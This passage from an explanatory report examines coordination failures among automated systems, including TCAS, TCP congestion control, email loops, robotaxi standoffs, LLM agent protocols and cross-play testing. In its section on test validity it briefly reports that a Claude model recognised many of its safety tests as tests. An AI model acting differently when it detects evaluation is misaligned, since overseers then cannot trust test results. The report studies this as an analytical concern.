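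When only one side follows a shared rule, the result can be worse than having no rule. Without TCAS, the Boeing would probably have stayed level, and the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. EUROCONTROL warns more generally that wrong responses can create greater risks than flying without the equipment.

Aviation authorities had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of its advisory, while the other crew followed its advisory, which was also to descend. The pilots saw each other and swerved, injuring 100 people. Japanese investigators wanted ICAO to stress that pilots must always follow advisories, but they didn't publish their recommendations until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

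### What changed afterwards

ICAO rules that took effect in November 2003 clarified which instructions pilots must put first. A pilot must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller has ordered something else, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take priority over TCAS.

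Engineers also fixed a weakness in the software. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advice if a crew didn't respond, but not while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as they can when both descend together. Version 7.1, published in 2008, detects this situation, reverses the advice to the crew that is obeying, and gives the other crew an advisory that matches what it is already doing. The address order doesn't apply here, because a crew that ignores its advice won't give way whatever its address. The new logic can act from ten seconds after the first advisory until four seconds before the closest approach, which would have been a window of about 22 seconds at Überlingen.

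European rules did not require the correction, version 7.1, on all large civil aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

Pilots still don't always follow TCAS advisories. EUROCONTROL found that crews had correctly followed 55 per cent of first advisories eight seconds after receiving them. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. TCAS usually intervenes early, however, and aircraft passed within 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally in only 1.1 per cent of cases. Airbus has reduced the dependence on pilots by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. About a third of its A320-family and A330 aircraft could do this by September 2021.

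The controller may also not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. Some countries now send advisories automatically to controllers' screens, but ICAO has published no common rules for using them.

### Two rules from computer networks

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California's Berkeley campus, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A 2,000-character page that had taken half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. Van Jacobson and Michael Karels explained why in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

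Under TCP, a widely used internet protocol, computers send data in packets. The receiver acknowledges each packet, and the sender resends any packet that isn't acknowledged in time. When many computers send at once, packets wait in queues. If the wait exceeds the sender's time limit, the sender transmits a second copy of a packet that was only late. The copies lengthen the queues, which makes more packets late. The network can end up carrying mostly duplicates even though every computer is following the protocol correctly.

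Under Jacobson's remedy, a sender starts with one packet and increases the number while acknowledgements come back. It treats a missing acknowledgement as a sign of congestion and halves the amount it can have in transit. After that, it adds only about one packet per round trip. It also doubles its wait after each failed attempt to resend the same packet.

Halving on failure and adding slowly on success also divides the link more evenly, even though no sender has a count of the others. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip, and sender A has 80 in transit while B has 20. When the link overflows, both halve, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. After the next overflow and refill, they are at 57.5 and 42.5. Each cycle halves the gap, provided both senders detect the overflow.

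Jacobson's method spread without a law requiring it. It came with the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system in 1988, and the internet's technical standards made it compulsory a year later, though nobody inspected computers for compliance. Adopters benefited immediately because they wasted less of their own capacity on duplicate data.

But a sender can gain by slowing down less than the others. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, a method that estimates a link's capacity and doesn't slow down at every lost packet. In laboratory tests, Ranysha Ware and colleagues (2019) found that one BBR connection could take about 40 per cent of a link it shared with 16 connections using older methods, when an equal share would have been about 6 per cent. Google did not design BBR to cheat, and it has since revised the method. But a better-performing system from one maker can still upset a balance that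 depends on everyone reacting to the same signal.

#### Stopping automatic replies

If two people go on holiday and each has a program that answers every email, one message between them can start an endless exchange. Each message produces exactly one reply, so the loop gain is 1. On a mailing list the gain can be much larger. If a list has 50 members who all use such programs, and replies go to the whole list, one message from outside produces 50 replies. Those produce 2,450 more, because each program answers the other 49.

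RFC 3834, an internet standard that Keith Moore wrote in 2004, sets rules for programs that reply to email automatically. A program should label its replies with an "Auto-Submitted" header and should not answer messages that carry that label. It can also leave the return address on its replies empty. A program that sends holiday replies should wait several days before sending the same person the same reply again, with seven days as the suggested default. This last rule ends a loop even if the other program follows none of the rules.

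Mail servers count hops to stop a different kind of loop, in which two servers keep forwarding the same message to each other. Each server adds a line to the message's header, and a server can reject a message that has too many of these lines. The main standard for mail transfer suggests a limit of at least 100. The hop count alone would not stop two holiday programs from replying to each other, because each reply is a new message and its count starts again.

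### Breaking a tie without a message

Aircraft can use their addresses to break a tie because they can exchange messages. Systems that can't do so can leave the choice to chance. Suppose three identical cars arrive at a junction together, any of them could safely go first, and only one can go at a time. In each round, each car independently moves with probability 1/3. The probability that exactly one car moves is

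3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9

The cars therefore need an average of 2.25 rounds for one to get through, or about 11 seconds if a round takes five seconds. On average, no car moves in 8 of 27 rounds, and two or three cars start and have to brake in another 7.

Cars with identical fixed timers would instead start and stop together, in a livelock that may never end. Small differences between sensors might eventually break the pattern, but a maker shouldn't rely on that.

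The probability doesn't have to match the number of cars closely. Two cars that each move with probability 1/3 also have a 4/9 chance of success per round, but with ten cars the chance drops to about 9 per cent. Ethernet, a standard for wired networks, dealt with this on early shared cables by making devices choose from a wider range of random delays after each collision. Cars could similarly become less likely to move after each false start.

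A maker can gain by breaking the random rule. If one of the three cars moves in every round and the others keep to 1/3, the standoff ends in any given round only if both of the others hold back, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. The probability is the same when all three follow the rule, so the standoff lasts just as long on average, but the car that breaks the rule always goes first. If all three makers break it this way, no car ever gets through.

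A fixed order is quicker and avoids false starts, but it must always put one party first. In much of the United States, when two drivers reach an all-way stop at the same time, the one on the left gives way to the one on the right. If four cars arrive together, each has a car on its right, so the rule doesn't settle who goes first. Transponder addresses avoid this problem because one number is always the lowest. Priority can also depend on the slope of the road, though this doesn't help on a flat street. Where a narrow road has no room for two cars to pass, California law requires the driver going downhill to give way to the one coming up, and to back up if necessary.

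### What cars can tell each other

In 2020, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published J3216, a classification of cooperation between automated vehicles. It distinguishes sharing status, sharing intent, seeking agreement and following directions, for example when a road authority closes a lane.

With status-sharing, a car sends its position, speed and heading, typically ten times a second, and it may add what its sensors detect. Before the MIT and Cornell cars collided in 2007, such messages could have let MIT's car identify the slow object beside it as a vehicle. They would help less in a standoff like the one in Austin, where the cars had presumably already detected one another. With intent-sharing, a car could announce that it was about to reverse, but two cars might both announce that they would wait, and they would still need a way to decide which goes first. When cars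 seek agreement, one proposes a plan and the others accept or refuse. This is the most flexible approach, but a car needs a fallback if an answer is late or never comes. TCAS coordinates aircraft using announcements of intent and a fixed order, which suggests that cars could settle simple encounters without negotiating.

The technology has existed for more than two decades. In 1999 the American communications regulator set aside 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for road traffic. The Department of Transportation proposed in 2017 to require messaging equipment in all new cars, but never adopted the rule. In 2020 the communications regulator gave 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses. It assigned the rest to a radio technology based on mobile phone standards, which can't exchange messages with the older equipment. The change hurt only the carmakers that had already installed the older radios.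 In Europe, Volkswagen began fitting the older type to its Golf in 2019, while China chose the newer one.

Early buyers also get little for their money. If 10 per cent of cars have the equipment and cars meet at random, both cars have it in only 1 per cent of meetings. If half of cars have it, that rises to 25 per cent. Drivers keep cars for many years, so even if every new car had to have the equipment, it would take well over a decade for most cars on the road to have it.

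A car also needs a way to verify the messages it receives. The standards use digital signatures, which can prove that an approved device sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the message is true. A car with a faulty satellite receiver can sign the wrong position, and a dishonest owner might invent a reason for others to give way. The receiving car therefore has to check important messages against its own sensors. Cars also change their identifiers regularly to protect privacy, so a tie-break would need an identifier that stayed the same throughout an encounter, and a rule against changing it to get a better place in the order.

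#### Prediction instead of messages

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla are not known to use messages between cars to settle who goes first, so their robotaxis in Austin rely on their own sensors and software.

There is a good argument that driverless cars can manage without a radio link to each other. A robotaxi already has to predict what cyclists, pedestrians and twenty-year-old cars will do from what it can sense, because none of them will send it a message. If it predicts well enough for them, it should be able to handle another robotaxi too. Waymo's low crash rate among human drivers supports this argument, since its cars achieved it without messages from the vehicles around them. A radio link also gives attackers a new way in.

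The argument is much weaker for a standoff between two cars. Each car's next move depends partly on what the other does, so there may be no fixed plan to predict. Better prediction would reduce surprises, such as a car that suddenly reverses, but it can't settle which of two equally cautious cars goes first.

A visible signal might be enough. The law already requires cars to signal turns with indicators, which every driver can read. Makers could agree on a light that meant "I am waiting for you". They would have to choose the signal carefully, because drivers in some places flash their headlights to give way and in others to claim the road.

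### Why some rules last

The early history of TCAS shows how much a shared safety system depends on what its first users gain. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters but, according to the FAA, produced too many false alarms in busy airspace. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. TCAS instead used the transponders that airliners and many small aircraft already carried, so an airline that bought it was immediately protected from most other traffic.

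Even so, TCAS became universal in American airliners only after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. Congress then required the system, and the final deadline for passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats was the end of 1993. In Europe, the current rule covers turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. European Union (2025) extended it to allow ACAS Xa. Jacobson's method and the rules for automatic replies spread without such a law, because they solved a problem for the people who adopted them.

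A mandate matters more when someone can gain by breaking the rule. When two aircraft are about to collide, neither crew can gain by flying in the direction assigned to the other. But a sender on a crowded network can send data faster by breaking the rule, and a robotaxi company could save a few seconds per standoff by making its cars pushier. Someone would therefore need to check that robotaxis followed a common rule.

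The rules that lasted also govern only a few decisions. TCAS advises pilots only about vertical movement, usually for less than a minute. Jacobson's method controls how much data a computer sends, regardless of content. A narrow rule is easier to test, and makers can adopt it without revealing how the rest of their product works.

Shared rules can also work, within limits, when one party doesn't follow them. TCAS chooses its own escape from an aircraft that can't coordinate, and a holiday auto-reply program stops after one reply. But these fallbacks still need something from the other party, such as a working transponder in the case of TCAS. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil although both had TCAS. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, which made the jet invisible to the Boeing's TCAS and put the Embraer's own TCAS on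 standby. All 154 people on the Boeing died.

Robotaxis could avoid the slow start that has held back messages between ordinary cars. A few companies own nearly all of them, and the cars already have data links. If a state required robotaxis to exchange messages as a condition of operating, any two that met would be able to do so from the first day. The rule could apply only to cars blocking each other at a standstill and require the one with the shorter clear distance behind it to reverse, with a number to break ties. A car that received no message would drive as it does now. A human driver stuck between two robotaxis would not receive the messages, so the robotaxis would still need to detect that driver and leave room.

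## What agent communication standards cover and leave out

Unlike the robotaxis in Austin, LLM agents from different makers have shared formats for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as a database or a calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets an agent hand work to another developer's agent. Payment protocols let a shop check that a person has authorised an agent to buy something.

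Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google published A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) launched it as one of its projects that June. The founding members included Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Salesforce, and IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A in August, according to an article on the Agentic AI Foundation's website. The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026 (Google Open Source Blog, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026).

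Google also wrote the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. To keep AP2 independent of any one platform, Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on replacing passwords (Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). OpenAI and Stripe have a competing standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

MCP is the most widely used of these standards. Its four main toolkits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Automated systems often download the same toolkit repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many agents use MCP. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* counts more than 150 organizations as supporters of A2A, but some may have done little more than endorse it.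 AP2 was still in early pilots in July 2026, according to *AP2*, a guide by Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Maya asks her agent to buy waterproof walking boots for at most $120 while she is at work. The shop's agent comes from another developer.

Before Maya leaves, her agent drafts two permissions, which AP2 calls open mandates. One limits what the agent may buy and the other how it may pay. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, shows her the terms on a screen. She confirms them with a fingerprint, and the same code signs both mandates. Each mandate names her agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use it.

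Her agent then finds the shop's agent by fetching its agent card, a file at a standard address on the shop's website. The card lists the agent's name, skills and accepted login methods. Maya's agent checks the website's certificate, as a browser does. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also allows the shop to sign the card but doesn't require it. The shop's agent must authenticate every request it receives.

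Maya's agent requests the boots in an A2A message. The shop's agent opens a task, gives it a number and marks it as "working". It may use MCP to look up the stock in the shop's database. If it needs her size, it marks the task "input required", and Maya's agent replies.

Once they settle on a pair, the shop signs a checkout that lists the boots and the total. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify launched with several retailers in January 2026, provides a format for this. Maya's agent signs two closed mandates, one for the shop and one for the companies that handle the payment. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the terms.

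The company that holds Maya's card details compares the payment mandate with her limits and issues a payment token. Her agent passes the token to the shop along with the other mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches its checkout, and its payment processor charges the card. Both return signed receipts. The shop can also refuse to proceed until Maya approves the purchase herself, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains.

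AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all of this checking because it treats any agent as a potential attacker. A persuasive message from the shop's agent therefore can't raise Maya's $120 limit.

### Safeguards against getting stuck

The three protocols cover an orderly purchase well but provide much less for agents that block each other, repeat the same steps without progress or stop halfway.

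| Safeguard | MCP | A2A | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break rule | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loop detection or hop limit | Absent, but an optional trace identifier could help | Absent, but the specification recommends monitoring for unusual activity | Absent |
| Stating and withdrawing a commitment | Absent | No message for a commitment; agents must accept requests to cancel a task, but may fail to cancel it | Signed mandates required; early expiry recommended |
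| Signal of overload or a halt | No error code of its own | Overload error recommended; no signal for a halt | Left to other protocols |
| Record of who is responsible | Optional, with unverified names | Authentication required; audit trail recommended | Signed mandates and receipts required |

#### Ties and loops

Within one A2A task, one agent asks and the other answers, so it is clear whose turn it is. When each agent opens a task with the other, it can be unclear which request goes first. For example, two companies' scheduling agents might try to move the same meeting at once, one asking for Tuesday and the other for Wednesday. If each waits for an answer to its own request before replying to the other's, they deadlock. If each accepts the other's request, their calendars will show the meeting on different days.

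TCAS resolves a similar clash between aircraft by comparing their transponder addresses. Agents could compare web addresses, but alphabetical order would favour the same company every time. They could instead hash both addresses together with the date, and let an odd result favour one company and an even result the other. Task numbers would work poorly, because the agent that receives a request assigns its number and could choose one that loses.

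A2A's default setting can also contribute to a deadlock. Unless the sender asks for an immediate reply, the receiving agent must wait to answer until the task has finished or needs input. If the receiver can't finish without opening a new task with the sender, and the sender does nothing else while it waits, both are stuck. But another passage in the specification requires an immediate answer, so two developers could follow different passages and build agents that don't work together.

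Loops can be harder to notice, because a request may pass through several companies before it returns to the first agent. Mail servers stop loops by limiting the number of hops, but this works less well when agents split up their work. If every agent passes a request to two others, ten hops produce 2,046 requests. The mail standard suggests a limit of 100 hops, which could allow more than 10³⁰ requests.

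Internet telephony had the same problem, because a call can ring several phones and each may forward it again. RFC 5393, a standard from 2008, requires servers that split a call to check for loops. It also limits how many copies of a call can exist at once, and servers must divide that limit among the branches. Agents could use a similar limit on the total number of requests. If a task starts with an allowance of 64 requests, and each request uses one and divides the rest among the requests it triggers, the task cannot produce more than 64.

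Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes an optional MCP field for a trace identifier, which developers use to follow a request from one program to the next. If every agent passed on the same identifier, an agent could recognise its own request when it came back. But no agent has to pass it on, and some companies replace identifiers that arrive from outside.

#### Promises and cancellations

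A2A has no message type for making a promise. An agent that offers to hold the boots until six o'clock has to say so in ordinary text, and the other agent has to decide whether the offer is firm. Older standards for software agents, written around 2000 by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), had separate message types for inviting bids, making a proposal and accepting one.

For purchases, signatures fill this gap. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the shop's signature shows that it will honour the listed price, and a checkout lasts six hours unless the shop sets a different time. But a free restaurant reservation involves no payment, so AP2 would not stop assistants from booking every table in town.

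Commitments are also hard to withdraw. An A2A agent can ask another to cancel a task, but the request may come too late, and cancelling doesn't undo steps already taken. AP2 has a rule to stop Maya's agent from buying the boots twice. After presenting her open mandates to one shop, the agent must not present further ones until it receives a signed rejection. If that shop's agent halts before it replies, an agent that follows the rule literally can't try another shop. Maya would have to step in, or wait for the permission to expire and sign a new one.

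#### Overload and halts

A2A recommends that agents limit how many requests they accept and return an error when a sender exceeds the limit. Agents have the option of telling the sender how long to wait, which can matter when many senders retry at once. If an agent can handle 100 requests a second and 1,000 others each retry once a second, the retries alone are ten times its capacity. The specification recommends waiting longer after each failed attempt to deliver a notification, but it doesn't recommend this for ordinary requests.

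An agent has no standard way to signal to other agents that its operator has halted it. Its tasks may stay marked as "working" indefinitely because tasks have no deadline field. A client could set its own time limit, but reaching that limit would not show whether the other agent had stopped or was only slow.

Changes to MCP in July 2026 made it simpler but left more of this to developers. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the removal of "ping", a message for checking whether the other side still responds. If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client must send the request again under a new number. If the first request had already booked a flight, the second could book another unless the airline's software checks for duplicates.

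#### Who is responsible

MCP lets programs send their name and version, but nothing verifies this information, and the specification warns developers not to rely on it for security. The specification recommends a login system for connections over the web but doesn't require one. A2A requires authentication, which usually identifies a company's account. A shop that receives a request may still not know which person started the task, especially if the task passed through several agents.

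AP2 keeps by far the best record. Its mandates and receipts together show what Maya allowed, what the shop offered and what her agent accepted. But AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign the mandates on her behalf, in which case the signature proves only that the provider vouched for her consent. If her agent delegated the shopping to another agent, the current version of AP2 would not cover the handover.

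A good record is also not enough to determine who pays for a mistake. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the records as evidence to help payment networks assign liability, but doesn't specify whether the user, the agent's developer, the shop or the payment network would be at fault for a mistaken purchase. Mastercard has contributed another specification, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised (PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*).

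### Work on the gaps

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that agents need shared systems outside the agents themselves, much as online shopping needed encrypted connections. They propose tying an agent's actions to the identity of a person or company that can be held to account. They also propose giving each running copy of an agent an identifier, which could carry information about what it is and who has certified it, and suggest mechanisms for enforcing commitments between agents.

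An identifier can help people end a loop, although it doesn't stop one by itself. Two companies whose agents kept undoing each other's work, as the Wikipedia bots Mathbot and FrescoBot did, would need to know whom to contact. An identifier that stayed the same everywhere would reduce privacy, because shops could combine their records of what one person's agent had done. A separate identifier for each shop would reduce that risk, but someone would still need to be able to link it to the person after an incident.

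In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the American standards agency, asked the public for information on how to secure agents. In February it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper the same month on how companies could identify agents, control what they may do and log their actions. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but government buyers and industry bodies often adopt them.

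At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's core standards, a working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. A shop could then verify which company runs an agent, but not which customer sent it. Other IETF drafts propose a directory of agents and a login token that names both the user and the agent acting for them. A draft is weak evidence that a standard is coming, because anyone can submit one and it expires after six months unless renewed.

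Most of this work concerns identity and security. Much less of it covers how to handle ties, loops and halts, even though two agents with verified identities can still deadlock. The emphasis on identity and security is understandable, since fraud already costs companies money and they can adapt existing login systems.

### How far standards can help

One objection to relying on standards is that agents can exchange valid messages and still misunderstand each other. For example, a shop's agent might describe boots as waterproof when they only resist a light shower. The buyer could then end up with unsuitable boots even though every signature in the purchase was correct.

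FIPA tried to standardise the meaning of messages as well as their format. Under its rules, a program that sent an "inform" message had to believe the statement and want the receiver to believe it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody can inspect another program's beliefs to test whether it follows such a rule. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A signed checkout does roughly that, because it binds the shop to a price whatever either agent believed. Standards of this kind can't guarantee understanding, but they can make the final terms explicit enough for ordinary code to check, which protects Maya better against an unexpected price than against vague wording.

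Contradictions within a standard can make purchases fail. UCP's developers found one in AP2's documents, on how a shop must sign its checkout. One passage rules out a common type of signature that another allows in some cases. If a shop relied on the permissive passage, agents that follow the stricter one could reject its checkouts. This failure would at least be visible, because the purchase would stop.

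Critics can also argue that a common protocol helps errors spread. Suppose each agent that picks up a harmful instruction passes it to 15 per cent of the agents it can reach. If each agent can reach five others, the loop gain is 0.75, and one case grows to an average of four, including the first, before the spread dies out. If a shared protocol raises the number of contacts to ten, the gain is 1.5 and the instruction keeps spreading. A fault in a common toolkit can also reach many makers at once, without passing from agent to agent. In 2014 Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, exposed about half a million websites.

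The same connections make repairs easier. One correction to the library fixed Heartbleed for every website that installed it, whereas a hundred separately written programs might have needed a hundred corrections. Companies can also use shared formats to apply limits. MCP now puts the name of the requested tool where network equipment can read it without opening the rest of the message, so a company can count calls to each tool and cut off a runaway agent. A common protocol is probably safer than many private ones if it has such limits, but could be worse if it doesn't.

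The third concern is that early standards may entrench the companies that wrote them. Google started A2A and AP2 and helped to start UCP. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group developing the payment specifications, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on agent authentication. The first version of AP2 was designed around credit and debit cards and left bank transfers and digital currencies for later, according to the AP2 website. That order suits the card networks, although cards were also the obvious place to start.

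Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that agent payments without strong safeguards risk fragmentation and unclear accountability. His organization writes standards, so it has an interest in this argument, but small shops would struggle to support a different system for every large company's agent. Handing the protocols to independent foundations also limits the founders' control, at least formally. Early design choices can also change. MCP dropped sessions in July 2026 despite its huge number of users, and its maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

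A2A also lets developers add rules without waiting for its sponsors. Any agent can declare an extension on its card, mark it as required and refuse clients that don't support it. Developers could introduce a hop limit or a request allowance this way, and companies would have a reason to adopt either one, because they pay for every call their agents make to a language model. A tie-break rule may be harder to introduce, because each company would want to know how often the rule would decide against it.

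## Joint testing and pooled incident records

Two agents can follow the same protocol and still never close a deal. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each respond to an offer by proposing the midpoint of the last two offers, in whole dollars, but the buyer's agent rounds down and the seller's rounds up. Once the buyer's agent has offered $50 and the seller's has asked for $51, the midpoint is $50.50, so they repeat those offers until someone stops them.

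A conformance test checks one system against a specification, usually by sending it scripted messages and examining its replies. Both agents would pass, because every offer they make is valid. Their makers' own trials could easily miss the problem too. If the maker of the buyer's agent tests it with its own seller's agent, and both round down, the two settle at $50. A cross-play test, which runs systems from different makers together, would expose the loop almost immediately.

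Conformance tests are still worth doing first. Ten systems need only ten tests, and when a pair later fails, the results help show whether one side broke the rules.

### Joint tests in trading, aviation and health care

European trading rules require conformance tests, which check that a firm's systems interact properly with those of the exchange (European Commission, 2016). The firm must also test each trading algorithm before using or substantially changing it, to make sure it doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. Article 10 of the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires the firm to test once a year whether its systems can withstand heavier order flow or market stress. This test must include at least twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months.

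The firms run these tests themselves. A companion rule requires exchanges to provide a simulated market that can include disorderly conditions, and requires their members to certify that they have tested their algorithms. But rival firms don't bring their own trading programs to the simulation. If it replays recorded orders, those orders stay the same whatever the new algorithm does, so no feedback can build into a flash crash. Simulated traders that respond to the algorithm make the test more realistic, but how realistic depends on how well their designer has guessed competitors' behavior.

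Firms rarely publish what these tests catch, so it is hard to judge how many crashes the tests have prevented. The rules have applied since January 2018 and did not prevent the European flash crash of May 2022, but a trader's mistake started that crash.

Under a regulation the SEC adopted in 2014, each American exchange chooses members that must join a yearly test of its backup systems, and coordinates the test with the rest of the industry. Firms also rehearse the market-wide trading halts. While preparing for one of these rehearsals, the exchanges discovered that their plans for reopening conflicted, which none of them could have found by testing its own computers. However, firms send dummy orders in rehearsals, so these can't show whether their real programs would all stop buying at once.

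Aviation engineers directly test how systems on different aircraft interact. To develop ACAS Xa, the newer alternative to TCAS, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a statistical model of air traffic from radar recordings and ran millions of simulated encounters, including some in which only one aircraft had the new software. Industry committees in the United States and Europe set the standard that every manufacturer's equipment must meet, so manufacturers don't have to bring their products together for each simulation.

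This approach depends on shared software and a fairly simple situation, with two aircraft and a few possible manoeuvres. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee a quick repair. EUROCONTROL had proposed the correction to TCAS's reversals before the Überlingen collision, but European rules didn't require it until well over a decade later.

The closest precedent for joint testing of LLM agents is probably the Connectathon, an event that health-software companies have attended since 1999. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), a body set up by health professionals and the software industry, organises it. Engineers from rival companies connect their products and exchange records of invented patients while neutral monitors check the results. To pass, a product typically has to work with products from three other companies.

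Attendance is voluntary, but hospitals can ask for the results when they choose a supplier. When engineers find a fault, such as one product misreading another's dates, they can often correct the code on the spot. Because IHE publishes only successes, companies are more willing to bring unfinished products, but outsiders can't count the faults the event has caught.

### How many tests are enough

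Suppose ten vendors each have four versions of an agent in use. Those 40 systems form 780 pairs, 720 of which combine different vendors' agents, and 9,880 groups of three.

Each combination also needs many trials. If a pair fails with probability *p* each time it meets, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

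(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *N*

After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can conclude only that the pair fails in less than about 1 per cent of meetings. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a pair that meets a million times a day could fail 100 times a day.

Testing every pair 30,000 times takes 23.4 million trials, and testing every group of three as many times takes about 296 million. At ten cents a trial, the pairs would cost $2.3 million and the groups of three almost $30 million.

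Testing has to start over after every update, because the earlier trials involved a different program. If each vendor replaces one of its four versions every month, 345 of the 780 pairs include at least one new version, and retesting them costs about $1 million a month. A change to a language model that several vendors rent can alter many of the systems at once, perhaps without the vendors knowing exactly what changed.

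Testers can reduce the work by starting with the most common meetings. If three of the 40 systems handle 80 per cent of the traffic and meet at random, 64 per cent of all meetings involve only those three. Testing them takes six combinations, counting each system with a copy of itself. Testers can also run five agents at a time, which covers ten pairs per run, so about 80 groups are enough to include every pair. But when a group fails, they have to work out which of the five agents were responsible.

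The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand negotiations over the same pair of boots, with the same instructions, may reveal little more than the first fifty. Choosing difficult situations finds faults faster, but the failure rate in those trials doesn't describe ordinary use. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often each situation arises. They roughly know this for aircraft, but nobody has comparable data for agents.

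### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play matters even more for systems that learn, because they can develop habits that work only with their training partners. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Programs that had learned by playing with copies of themselves scored about 24 out of 25 with a copy, but only about 2.5 with a program trained separately by the same method.

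The programs had developed private codes. In one, a hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card", while in another a hint about blue cards might mean the same thing. Hu and colleagues used a method called other-play, which shuffles the colours between partners during training so that a code based on a particular colour stops working. This raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 15, and to 22 when they also changed the training in another way. A maker can therefore prepare its system to work with unfamiliar systems without access to their source code. But shuffling works only where the designer knows which features are interchangeable, and few features of a real negotiation are as clearly interchangeable as the colours in a card game.

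Other researchers test how agents behave among unfamiliar partners. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, places trained programs in simulated societies with programs they did not encounter in training. The 2024 Concordia contest judged LLM agents partly on how well they cooperated with agents their designers had not seen. Microsoft has published the code of its simulated marketplace, so rival developers could also use it to test their agents together.

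In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their guide, which the Australian government supported, recommends testing in stages, from simulation towards real use. It covers only agents that a single organisation controls and leaves those under separate control to future work.

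Government institutes have so far mostly tested agents one at a time. In July 2025 an international network of AI safety institutes published a joint exercise on agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Institutes from several countries worked on the same tests, but the tests did not require rival agents to interact. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. This was unusual for competitors, but the tests again examined one model at a time.

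Some public events have mixed rival models. Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament in August 2025 between models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it reveals little about misunderstandings. AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, is closer to ordinary work. Since April 2025 it has given agents from different developers their own computers, a shared chat and goals such as raising money for charity. It is a demonstration without controlled comparisons. As of early December 2026, no government institute seems to have published a systematic cross-play test of rival companies' agents.

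#### Whether the results carry over

Even a thorough test may not predict what happens in use. Reid and colleagues make this kind of validity central to their guide, because a simulation can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. A test host might give every shopping agent the same neutral instructions, while real companies tell theirs to protect margins or close deals quickly. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, small differences in the wording of instructions changed prices, so a test with the wrong instructions could easily miss the problem.

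A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified many of its safety tests as tests. The parties that deal with a system also adapt to it after release. If sellers learn that a popular shopping agent accepts the first offer it receives, they will adjust their offers, and the market will soon differ from the one in the test.

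Cross-play results are therefore more reliable when they show a failure than when they show none. Two systems that deadlock in a realistic simulation probably need repair, but even those that pass need a cautious release. European trading firms must set limits in advance on a new algorithm's orders and positions, and agent developers could similarly start with small purchases that users can cancel.

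### Reconstructing a crash from everyone's records

American regulators took almost five months to publish their main findings on the 2010 flash crash. The CFTC could use CME's complete records of E-mini trading. The SEC had no equivalent for shares, which traded on many exchanges, so it had to collect and match data from each.

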